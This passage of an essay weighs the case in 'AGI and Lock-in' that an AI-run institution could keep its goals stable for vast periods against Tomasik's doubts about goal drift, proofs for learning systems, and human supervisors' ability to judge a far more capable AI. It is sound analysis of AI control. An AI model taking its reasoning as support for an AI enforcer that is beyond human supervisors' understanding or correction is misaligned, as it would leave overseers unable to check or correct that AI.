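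| Votes remove mistakes | the error rate of a panel with a known correlation | how often new cases will mislead every judge |
| Resets stop changes from building up | how far a known kind of drift can go between resets | whether the original can still understand the world |
| "Weapon" keeps its meaning | the answers to old test cases that have changed | whether the rulings on new machines are right |

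Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman treat storage as a solid part of their case, but they say only that an institution could, more likely than not, eliminate nearly all the internal drift it wanted to.

No government has been stable for anything like a billion years, which might seem to count against a billion-year claim. Defenders of the claim reply that the usual causes of collapse, such as invasion, rebellion and the death of leaders, would matter less to a dominant institution run by AI. This is a fair reason not to project past failure rates forward, but one of their own examples suggests that removing one well-known cause of failure may not extend a system's life very much if several others remain. They mention an analysis by the researcher Anders Sandberg, which indicates that the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer if people did not age.

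Tomasik is more doubtful. He finds it "very unclear" how likely a civilisation is to preserve its goals for a long time, but leans towards thinking it is "pretty hard". He accepts that goals could become stable, because drift may continue until a civilisation reaches a state in which its goals no longer change, just as a rolling golf ball may eventually fall into a hole and stay there. But he notes that people can edit a computer's goals far more easily than evolution can alter a brain, so without strong safeguards AI might speed up drift.

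He also argues from typicality. Life has existed for billions of years, and its values have kept changing, so it would be surprising if the people of this century happened to have the values that lasted. This argument counts more against the survival of present human values than against the enforcer. A and B might sign their treaty long after today's values have disappeared, and they need only one clause of it to last.

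The two sides disagree partly because they address different questions. *AGI and Lock-in* is about what an institution could achieve if it made stability a priority and could defend itself, while Tomasik asks what future civilisations will actually do, including those with many competing powers. He could be right about most civilisations even if A and B succeeded. But some of his doubts are about the enforcer's design. He is sceptical about proofs for learning systems and questions whether a human supervisor could understand a far more capable AI well enough to judge its decisions.
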